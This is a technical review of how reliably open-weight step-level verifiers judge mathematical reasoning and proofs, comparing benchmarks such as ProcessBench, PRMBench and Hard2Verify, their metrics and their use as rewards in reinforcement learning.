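# How reliable open-weight step-level verifiers are on open-ended reasoning

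## Step-level verifiers and how their reliability is measured

A step-level verifier is a model that checks a written chain of reasoning, either by judging whether each step is correct or by identifying the first incorrect step. The reasoning usually comes from a large language model working through a mathematics problem. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several candidate solutions. They also use them in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a problem and training makes the attempts that earn high rewards more likely. A verifier's verdict can serve as that reward.

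Many verifiers are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them, whereas closed models are available only as a service. Researchers built and tested most open-weight verifiers on closed-form problems, which have a short final answer that a program can compare with a known key. Open-ended problems, of which mathematical proofs are the standard example, have no such key. Success on closed-form mathematics therefore doesn't show whether an open-weight verifier still works on proofs, how it compares there with a closed model, or whether a developer can safely train on its verdicts.

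### Right answers and sound reasoning

The easiest way to grade a closed-form solution is to check only its final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) noted that this gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning.

Solutions with a correct final answer are more likely to contain a wrong step when the problem is harder. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics check solutions written by twelve open-weight models. Among the solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and in 18.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. On two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the shares were 32.2% and 51.8%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are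 out of date. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found an even larger share of flawed solutions on inequality problems. OpenAI's o1 found the right answer to 62.5% of the problems, but only 8.0% of its solutions had both the right answer and correct steps. For Grok 3 mini, the figures were 71.5% and 6.0%.

Stronger models may need this caution less. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models. But a right answer can also mislead the judge. In one example from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a solution whose reasoning the experimenters had shuffled. The model solved the problem itself, found that the student's answer of 19 hours was right, and passed the solution, treating the incoherent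 order as merely "not ideal". This single case doesn't show how often such errors occur, but it shows that even a capable model can rely on the answer instead of checking the steps.

Graders can't judge a proof by its last line, because the problem already states the conclusion and good and bad attempts both end with it. According to *QEDBENCH* (2026), human graders follow the chain of implication from hypothesis to conclusion and penalise broken links, unstated constraints and circular arguments. Lightman and colleagues made the general point in 2023 that, without an easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct is the same task as finding its first mistake.

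### Process reward models and generative critics

Verifiers come in two main designs. A process reward model, or PRM, gives each step a number. In the notation of Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, the score of step $t$ is

$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ are the steps up to and including step $t$, $f_\theta$ is the trained network, and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. The developer builds one by taking a language model and training it on steps that carry a label, usually "correct" or "incorrect". One pass over the solution then yields every score. To get a verdict out of a score, somebody must choose a threshold, and a threshold that suits easy problems need not suit hard ones.

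A generative critic is a language model that reasons in text about a solution before giving its verdicts. A general model can do this with a suitable prompt and no special training. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which the problem was to find a whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The solution correctly reduced 568° to 208°, then asserted that $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$. The critic, the open-weight QwQ-32B-Preview, went through the solution paragraph by paragraph and flagged this identity as doubtful. It tried $\theta = 30^\circ$, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and identified that step as the first error.

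A PRM cannot run such an experiment because it must score the step in the same pass that reads it. The critic can, but it uses much more computation. In principle, the critic also gives a written reason that a person can inspect, though the verdict can be wrong even when the reason is fluent.

### Where step labels come from

A PRM learns from labelled steps, so the labels' meaning determines what it learns to detect. The best-known human labels are PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released with their paper. It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. In nearly all of the data, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step. They knew the correct final answer but saw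 no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route. The team preferred to show them solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored well with the current PRM, because such a solution must contain at least one mistake that the PRM had missed.

Labour of this kind is expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to do without it. They took a partial solution that ended at the step in question and let a language model, the "completer", finish it $N$ times. They then compared the resulting answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. A "hard" label counts the step as good if at least one continuation succeeds, and a "soft" label records the share that do:

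$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if some } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which can differ from whether the step is true. A false step gets a good label if a completer corrects or ignores it and still reaches $a^*$. In a hard problem, a weak completer may fail every time it continues from a true step, which then gets a bad label. When the team labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand, the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time at $N = 4$. Agreement fell as $N$ rose further, which they attributed to more bad steps being labelled good, since more attempts make it more likely that one will reach the answer by chance.

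*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) draws the clearest distinction between verifiers and value models. A verifier should judge whether the current step is correct. A model trained on sampled continuations instead estimates future success, which makes it what reinforcement learning calls a value model. This training method can't produce any labels for proofs, because it needs an answer key to check finished continuations against.

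Step labels can also come from sources that don't use an answer key. A developer can ask a strong language model to label each step, or take labels from Lean, a language for formal proofs in which a computer checks every step. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic reasoning chains in which each step cites a rule and its supporting facts. Each step is labeled according to whether it is valid given the steps before it.

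### ProcessBench and PRMBench

Two collections of labelled solutions became the standard tests of step-level verifiers and are still in use. ProcessBench, from the end of 2024, contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The verifier must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues stopped at the first error because the status of later steps is debatable. For example, if a solution finds $x = 2$ when the correct value is $x = 3$, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong value. At least three experts labelled each solution, with up to two more if they disagreed. The team dropped any solution on which no three experts agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, possibly including some of the hardest cases.

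The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, on a scale of 0 to 100. The first is how often the verifier locates the error at exactly the right step in flawed solutions, and the second is how often it marks correct solutions as error-free. In the original tests, the best existing PRM averaged 42.1. QwQ-32B-Preview, a general model used as a critic, scored 71.5, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, both closed models.

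The PRMs' labels were a big reason they did poorly, as Zhang and colleagues showed by training PRMs on four different sets of labels. They also ran the older best-of-8 test, in which the PRM picks one of eight solutions and only the final answer is scored.

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
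| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Sampled continuations, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Sampled continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

The PRM trained on human labels was clearly the best at finding errors, despite having the least data. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 95.0% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. The top three rows change order in best-of-8, where all four PRMs did worse than a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so a PRM is not penalized for accepting bad reasoning that leads to a right answer. Wang and colleagues also counted final answers, which helps to explain why they found their automatic labels better than PRM800K on MATH. Several PRMs seem to have come to tolerate bad reasoning in this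 way. In four of those that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score in a solution fell on the last step, which contains the answer, more than 40% of the time.

The same paper addressed this by keeping a training example only if the sampled continuations and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was. The resulting open-weight PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, above QwQ-32B-Preview but below o1-mini. So with better labels, a PRM could beat a good critic on this test. That result may not carry over to proofs, because most ProcessBench problems have a single answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later test on olympiad problems, classifies only 10.3% of ProcessBench problems as open-ended.

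*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) labels every step instead of only the first error. The researchers had GPT-4o insert specific faults into fully correct PRM800K solutions. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels in nine categories, including circular logic, contradictions between steps, missing prerequisites, and theorems applied outside their domain. One category has no errors and tests whether a verifier accepts several correct routes to the same answer. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found more than 92% of the alterations to be sound. The overall score is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for detecting correct steps and one for wrong ones. People scored 83.8, the best closed models 68.8, and the best open-weight PRM 68.2.

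Using GPT-4o to plant errors gives exact control over the kind of error, but the planted errors may not resemble those a model makes while trying to solve the problem. PRMBench also derives from PRM800K, which gives PRMs trained on those labels an unfair advantage, and *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes such models from the comparison.

PRMBench also showed a bias toward accepting steps, which a single overall score hides. ReasonEval-7B, an open-weight PRM, accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught 21.2% of the wrong ones. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B accepted 95.0% and caught 13.0%. The closed model GPT-4o was less biased, accepting 82.9% and catching 58.2%. Across seven PRMs, Song and colleagues found almost no relation between PRMBench score and success in best-of-8 selection (rank correlation −0.05).

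### The metrics, with an example

Most of the later experiments report a verifier's reliability through two rates. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of correct items that the verifier accepts. The true negative rate, TNR, is the share of wrong items that it rejects. An item may be a step or a whole solution. When the verifier passes something wrong, that is a false acceptance; when it fails something correct, that is a false rejection. Two averages summarise the pair:

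$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}{2}, \qquad \text{balanced F1} = \frac{2\cdot\text{TPR}\cdot\text{TNR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}.$$

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so it stays low if either rate is low. Zheng and colleagues call this measure "F1" and count a verifier as successful on a flawed solution only if it locates the error exactly. Pandit and colleagues introduced the name "balanced F1" to prevent confusion with the ordinary F1 score, which is calculated from precision and recall.

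Take a verifier that accepts 95% of correct steps and rejects 20% of wrong ones, which is close to ReasonEval-7B. Suppose it reads 1,000 steps of which 580 are correct, the proportion in Hard2Verify. It accepts 551 of the 580 correct steps and rejects 84 of the 420 wrong ones, so it is right 635 times, and its plain accuracy is 63.5%. Its balanced accuracy is 57.5 and its balanced F1 is 33.0. Some simple rivals put these numbers in proportion:

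| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 58.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| The example | 95 | 20 | 63.5 | 57.5 | 33.0 |
| Equal rates | 57.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Plain accuracy makes the lenient verifier look better than it is, and it changes with the share of steps that are correct. If 90% of the steps were correct, the same verifier would score 87.5% without being any better at finding mistakes. The two balanced measures do not depend on that share.

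Balanced F1 can also mislead, because it scores the example below a coin toss even though the example's verdicts carry a little information and a coin's carry none. Of the 887 steps that the example accepts, 551 (62%) are correct, compared with 58% of all steps. A balanced F1 under 50 therefore shows that at least one of the two rates is below 50, but not that the verdicts are worthless. With a PRM, the cause may be a badly placed threshold. It is safest to read TPR and TNR separately, because verifiers that make quite different mistakes can have the same balanced F1.

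### From step verdicts to a reward

A proof usually fails if any step is wrong, so a critic that gives a yes or no for every step passes a solution only if every verdict is yes. Numerical step scores can be combined in different ways. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that its step is correct given the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues took the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues argue that neither rule suits a PRM trained on sampled continuations, because its scores all predict the same final success. They found that selecting answers by the last step's score worked better for those models.

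Under the strict rule, error rates for whole solutions differ from those for single steps. The verifier from the example accepts 95% of correct steps and 80% of wrong ones. If its mistakes on different steps are independent, a ten-step solution with no wrong steps passes with probability $0.95^{10}$, about 60%. A solution with exactly one wrong step passes with probability $0.95^9 \times 0.8$, about 50%. Real mistakes are rarely independent, so the true figures will differ. The solution-level verdict is also more forgiving in one respect, because a verifier that rejects a flawed solution still counts as right even if the step it rejected was correct.

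Training turns the verdict into a number, and the most common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It comes from the DeepSeekMath project, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts. The model in training, called the policy, writes a group of $G$ solutions to one problem, and each solution $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. On a closed-form problem the reward is typically 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. On a proof the verifier's verdict takes the place of the key. GRPO then computes an advantage for each solution, which says how far it did better or worse than the rest of its group:

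$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If a solution's advantage is positive, the update makes its tokens (word fragments) more likely, and if the advantage is negative, less likely. One safeguard limits the size of each update, and another penalises drift from a fixed reference model. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates its baseline with a second network that is often as large as the policy. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the group average as GRPO's replacement for that network.

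In this basic form, every step of a solution gets the same advantage, including flawed steps. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a variant that uses step scores directly. Each step gets its own normalised reward, and a token's advantage is the sum of the rewards from the steps that follow. Early results with step rewards were encouraging on closed-form problems. Wang and colleagues used PPO with a reward after each step to raise the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. A single reward at the end, from a model that scored whole solutions, raised it to 81.8%.

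The formula also determines how a verifier's mistakes affect training. If the policy writes eight proofs and the verifier passes four, each of those gets an advantage of +1 and each of the others gets −1. If it passes only one, that proof gets about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38. So on a hard problem, where nearly every attempt fails, one false acceptance gives a flawed proof the largest advantage in the group. If the verifier rejects all eight, including the only sound proof, every reward is zero. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that identical rewards make all the advantages zero, so the policy has nothing to learn from. The same happens when a lenient verifier passes all eight.

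## The Hard2Verify test on olympiad proofs

ProcessBench and PRMBench contain few proofs, and their solutions come from models much weaker than the best of 2025. Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research built Hard2Verify to test step-level verifiers on olympiad proofs written by stronger models. The results date from October 2025 and appeared at ACL, a conference on language processing, in July 2026.

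### Problems, solutions and labels

Hard2Verify uses 80 problems from ten competitions that became public in 2024 or 2025. Thirty-nine come from the shortlists of candidate problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and twelve from the Putnam, a university competition. Three closed models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote one solution per problem in marked steps, without web search or a code interpreter. Removing degenerate outputs and solutions that packed the argument into a few long steps left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, an average of 9.3 each. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended problems.

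Turing, a company that supplies expert-made data, provided 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators had the official solution as an example of a valid approach and could use computer algebra and language models. After one annotator graded a solution, it went through three rounds of review. Grading took an average of 90 minutes per solution and review another 63, for a total of more than 500 hours.

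Under the grading rules, a step passes only if its calculations are right, its conclusion follows from earlier correct steps, and every theorem it uses applies. Annotators have to confirm any claim that a second case "follows by a similar argument". A step that depends on an error is wrong even if its own algebra is sound. If a proof leaves out a whole case, no written step contains the fault, so annotators mark the last step as wrong.

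Under these rules, 1,080 steps (58%) are correct and 780 are wrong, but only 42 of the 200 solutions have no wrong step. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72.

The annotators also missed some errors. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, re-examined all 200 solutions and moved five of the 42 solutions labelled correct to the flawed group. A human expert confirmed the changes. One of the five concerns a large rectangle cut into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The solution claimed that every cut runs all the way across the large rectangle, so the pieces form parallel strips. A square whose top half stays whole and whose bottom half is divided in two by a vertical cut is a counterexample. The vertical cut ends in the middle of the top piece's lower side, where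 only two pieces have a corner. The rest of the proof fails because it uses the strips to count moves.

Five solutions are 12% of the correct group, so scores based on this group are less certain than they look. GPT-5, for instance, rejected six of the 42, and up to five of those rejections could have been right.

### Three tasks

On the step task, the verifier marks each step as correct or incorrect. The whole-solution task uses the same verdicts, and a solution passes only if all of its steps pass. On the first-error task, taken from ProcessBench, the verifier must identify the first incorrect step to get credit for catching a flawed solution. Pandit and colleagues score all three tasks by balanced F1.

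The Hard2Verify team tuned each PRM's threshold on 100 of the benchmark's responses. The published PRM scores also appear to come from about 100 responses rather than 200. The percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B match a set of 18 correct solutions and 82 flawed ones. If these are the same 100 responses used for tuning, the scores overstate the PRMs' performance. Either way, the sample is small. This PRM passed 10 of the 18 correct solutions, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 34% to 75%.

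### Results in October 2025

Hard2Verify tested 29 verifiers: seven closed critics, sixteen open-weight critics and six open-weight PRMs. Reasoning models ran at their highest effort setting. The table lists ten of the 29 verifiers.

| Verifier | Weights | Step TPR | Step TNR | Step F1 | Whole-solution F1 | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
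| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 88.1 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| o3 | closed | 95.1 | 62.3 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | open | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | open | 93.1 | 57.3 | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | open | 97.4 | 47.7 | 64.0 | 77.9 | 50.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | closed | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | open (PRM) | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
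| GPT-4.1 | closed | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | open | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Pandit and colleagues conclude that, "beyond a few standouts", open-weight verifiers lag closed ones. The standouts matter because a developer can choose the best open model. gpt-oss-120B scored within a point of o3 at judging individual steps, and only GPT-5 beat it at finding the first error. Two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, did worse than several open ones.

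GPT-5, the best closed model, still had a clear lead, which came entirely from catching more mistakes. It accepted almost the same share of correct steps as gpt-oss-120B, but of the 780 wrong steps, it missed 166 and gpt-oss-120B missed 299. GPT-5.4, a newer closed model, did not raise the top score; it scored 85.3 when *Reasoning Jury* (2026) repeated the step task.

The whole-solution scores are higher because that task ignores which step the verifier marks wrong. In the published scores, GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, and in 107 of those (72%) the first step it marked wrong was the one the experts had marked. gpt-oss-120B matched the experts' step in 81 of the 126 flawed solutions it rejected (64%), and gpt-oss-20B in 67 of 122 (55%). The two gpt-oss models perform almost equally on whole solutions, but the smaller one locates the first error less often. Some of the mismatched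 rejections are still sensible, because a verifier may miss the original error and catch a later step that depends on it. In other cases, the verifier marks a correct step wrong.

The first-error scores also depended on the prompt. The scores in the table come from asking directly for the first wrong step. Pandit and colleagues also asked for a verdict on every step and took the first "no" as the first error. This second method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8 and gpt-oss-20B from 45.3 to 57.7, but lowered the open-weight Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.5. They suggest that judging every step makes a model read more closely, which helps only if the model can judge the steps.

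### The fall from ProcessBench

The first-error task allows a comparison with ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Zhang and colleagues also reported its scores on the individual ProcessBench sets, which fell from 87.3 on GSM8K to 71.1 on Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

| Verifier | ProcessBench average | Omni-MATH only | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
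| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 71.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 66.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 52.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 43.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 21.0 | 8.4 |

The two Qwen PRMs lost about half of their Omni-MATH scores, and every other verifier in the table lost more than half. A good ProcessBench score was therefore a weak guide to how a verifier would do on these proofs. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because Zheng and colleagues scored open-weight critics on ProcessBench by majority vote over eight readings, while Hard2Verify used one. But the PRMs were scored on ProcessBench without voting, and their scores still fell.

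### Accepting almost every step

The weaker critics fail in the same way, by accepting nearly every step. As balanced F1 falls from one critic to the next, TNR drops towards zero and TPR rises towards 100. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 1,063 of the 1,080 correct steps and 701 of the 780 wrong ones. On the first-error task, it passed 41 of the 42 correct solutions but located the error in only 2 of the 158 flawed ones. It was usually right when it rejected a step, since 79 of the 96 steps it rejected were wrong. But as a judge of whole solutions, it would have accepted 132 of the 158 flawed proofs.

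The PRMs are less uniform. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 89.5% of correct steps but only 56% of correct solutions, because a single false rejection fails the whole proof. It also accepted 78% of incorrect steps. As a reward signal, it would penalize many sound proofs, and when it rejected a flawed one, it would often flag a correct step.

Pandit and colleagues read the output of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B (step TPR 97.0, TNR 36.5) to see what the lenient critics were missing. In one of their two examples, a solution to problem A6 of the 2023 IMO shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomial expressions were equal at one point, then treated them as equal everywhere and matched their coefficients. That inference is invalid. For example, $x^2$ and $x$ are equal at $x = 1$ but have different coefficients. The human annotators wrote that the equality was "not a polynomial identity, so coefficients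 need not match." Seed-OSS-36B marked the step correct without mentioning the generalisation.

The other example is Claude Sonnet 4's solution to problem A1 of the 2024 shortlist. In the part of the proof where $\alpha$ is a real number but not an even integer, Claude wrote $\alpha = m + \beta$ and treated the case where $m$ is odd and $2/3 \le \beta < 1$. The annotators pointed out that it ignored the case where $m$ is even and $0 < \beta < 1/3$, which includes numbers such as 2.2 ($m = 2$, $\beta = 0.2$). They also objected to its use of Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how the multiples of an irrational number spread out, because the solution never specified the estimate or the choice of $n$ that it needed. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step as correct.

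A line-by-line check of the algebra catches neither mistake. To catch the coefficient error, a verifier has to judge how much the evidence proves, and to catch the missing case, it has to consider possibilities the proof never mentions. Pandit and colleagues say the pattern recurred across several IMO-level problems, but they don't give a count.

Weak verifiers can also miss errors that a line-by-line check would catch. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines failures of the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench. In one, a solution simplified $(x - 16 + 100) - 25$ to $x + 44$, when the answer is $x + 59$. The verifier repeated the line instead of recalculating it, and accepted it. When the researchers altered the model's internal activations just before it wrote its comment on a step, it did the arithmetic and found the error. Applying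 the same change to every solution made the verifier catch more errors but also reject more correct work. Its leniency thus comes partly from its threshold for rejecting a step and partly from an inability to tell good steps from bad.

### Longer reasoning and majority voting

Models scored higher when they reasoned more. The gpt-oss models and GPT-5 have low, medium and high effort settings, which control how much they write before answering. Going from low to high raised gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6 on the step task and gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5 improved by about 12% of its low-effort score. The 13.1-point gain for gpt-oss-120B was about as large as the gap between it and GPT-5 when both ran at high effort.

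Majority voting didn't help gpt-oss-20B at low effort. Pandit and colleagues sampled 32 sets of verdicts per solution, drew between 4 and 16 at a time, and took the majority verdict on each step. The score stayed close to that of a single set of verdicts and well below the same model's score at high effort. They suggest that because each step builds on the one before, longer thinking helps more than several rushed judgements.

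A simpler explanation fits the leniency just described. A majority vote removes mistakes that differ from one reading to the next, but if a model passes the same wrong step in most of its readings, the vote passes it too. Rules that give more weight to a rejection can do better. Nie and colleagues improved the results of repeated votes on Hard2Verify by adjusting how many rejections it takes to fail a solution, and *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) tested stricter rules on the same benchmark.

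### Models checking their own proofs

Three of the verifiers had also written the solutions, so Pandit and colleagues could see how each judged its own work. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it. The effect was larger for Gemini, which accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly all correct steps, regardless of which model wrote them.

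Gemini was also worst at finding mistakes in its own solutions. GPT-5 had its lowest TNR on Gemini's solutions too, so Gemini's mistakes seem to be hard for any reader to spot. That would explain at least part of Gemini's poor result on its own solutions, though it may also have a blind spot for its own reasoning. All three verifiers caught mistakes most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models that wrote solutions.

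Hard2Verify also examined whether checking a proof is easier than writing one. For each solution, it compared the share of steps the model got right (the solve rate) with the share of those steps the same model judged accurately (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. The paper took this as reason for some optimism that a verifier might not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

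The comparison sets a low bar. If a share $s$ of the steps is correct, the verification rate is

$$v = s\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-s)\cdot\text{TNR},$$

so a verifier that accepts everything (TPR of 1, TNR of 0) has a verification rate of exactly $s$, the solve rate. It ties without checking anything. To come out ahead, a verifier only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. Llama-3.3-70B manages that over the whole benchmark. It judged 61.4% of all steps correctly, and 58.1% of them are correct, although it caught only a tenth of the errors.

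However, Pandit and colleagues also observe that the verifiers rank roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems, and they suggest that verifying may require a certain level of solving ability. The results are compatible with both ideas, since a model may find checking easier than solving and still be too weak to check a particular proof.

### What a random guess would score

Pandit and colleagues compare the scores with a "random guess" that has a TPR and a TNR of 50%, and so a balanced F1 of 50. This baseline suits yes-or-no verdicts but not the first-error task, where a guesser has to name one step out of about nine and can't be right half the time. The paper still uses it to describe the 37.3 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on that task as significantly below random.

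Suppose a guesser reports "no error" with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of the $n$ steps at random. It passes a correct solution with probability $q$, and it names the right step of a flawed one with probability $(1-q)/n$. Its balanced F1 is then

$$F = \frac{2q(1-q)}{nq + 1 - q}.$$

With $n = 9.3$ and $q = 1/2$, this comes to 9.7 on the 100-point scale. The best choice of $q$, about 0.25, gives 12.2. These figures are approximate because solutions differ in length. A guesser could do better by using the fact that errors tend to start after the first few steps, but even if the step it chose were right in one flawed solution out of five, it could not score more than about 19.

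A score of 37.3 is about three times what blind guessing would score. It is still poor, since this PRM located the error in only 23 of 82 flawed solutions, but its output is informative. The two Skywork PRMs, at 8.4 and 7.5, are the ones near chance. Llama-3.3-70B falls below chance because it hardly ever names a step. The mistaken baseline also confuses the comparison among smaller critics. Pandit and colleagues write that Seed-OSS-36B beats random guessing at finding errors and Qwen3-30B-A3B does not, but their table gives scores of 45.2 and 50.5 respectively, both far above chance.

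### Harder problems, stronger authors or stricter labels

Several changes could explain why scores fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The problems became harder and more open-ended, much stronger models wrote the solutions, and the labels became stricter. The drop alone doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Solution length is not a large part of the explanation, because solutions in ProcessBench's two olympiad-level sets average between 7.4 and 8.9 steps. The rule that an error invalidates every step that depends on it doesn't explain much either, since it leaves the position of the first error unchanged. The rule for missing cases could matter more, because it places the first error on the last step of some proofs, where a verifier might reasonably have objected earlier. Hard2Verify's annotators also settled disagreements through review, so the benchmark may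 have kept disputed solutions of the kind ProcessBench left out.

The rule on dependent steps does affect the step task and is unfair to PRMs. The 780 wrong steps fall in 158 solutions, an average of almost five each, so a verifier that misses one early error can get several steps wrong. The critics get the rule in their prompt, but PRMs don't take such instructions. Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first wrong one from their training data, so their PRMs never learned to score the steps after an error. The first-error scores are a better guide to what those PRMs can do.

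*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a controlled study by some of the same researchers, provides the best evidence on how verification depends on the problem and on the model that wrote the solution. It used 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o, each as both solution writer and verifier. The mathematics part covered 2,347 problems with known answers. Each model wrote 64 solutions per problem, and the verifiers judged eight of them, half correct and half wrong where possible, without seeing the answer key.

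As problems got harder, the verifiers accepted fewer correct solutions, which lowered their TPR, but their TNR showed no clear trend. This seems to be because a verifier often works out its own answer and compares it with the solution's answer. On a hard problem, the verifier's answer is more often wrong, and it then rejects a correct solution. In the hard group, 39.1% of false rejections contained a wrong answer of this kind.

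When stronger models wrote the solutions, the main effect was a lower true negative rate (TNR). Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models tend to contradict themselves or make arithmetic errors, which a verifier can catch. A strong model that misses a case early on carries the mistake through consistently, so the solution reads well and the error is harder to catch.

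The weak critics on Hard2Verify look more like the second pattern. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 90.5% of the correct solutions on Omni-MATH and 97.6% on Hard2Verify, while the share of errors it located fell from 28.2% to 1.3%. If harder problems were the main cause, its acceptance of correct solutions should have fallen too. Hard2Verify's breakdown by the model that wrote each solution also supports this reading, since Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were the easiest to find even though the problems and labelling rules were the same for all three models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fits the pattern less well. Its acceptance of correct solutions fell from 78.8% to 55.6% and its success at locating errors from 64.8% to 28.0%, so there was probably more than one cause.

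Zhou and colleagues also found that using a stronger verifier sometimes helps little. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve problems, but on hard mathematics it levelled off at about 65%. When they used verifiers to filter solutions written by strong models, GPT-4o did little better than the small Qwen2.5-7B, and neither raised the share of correct solutions by more than 10 percentage points.

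The plateau in the controlled study seems to contradict Hard2Verify, where the choice of verifier made a very large difference on very hard problems. The two studies probably differ because they tested different ranges of models. Two of the larger verifiers in the controlled study, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, scored only 26.4 and 51.8 on Hard2Verify's step task. A plateau among models of that strength doesn't rule out the improvement that appears with gpt-oss-120B or GPT-5.

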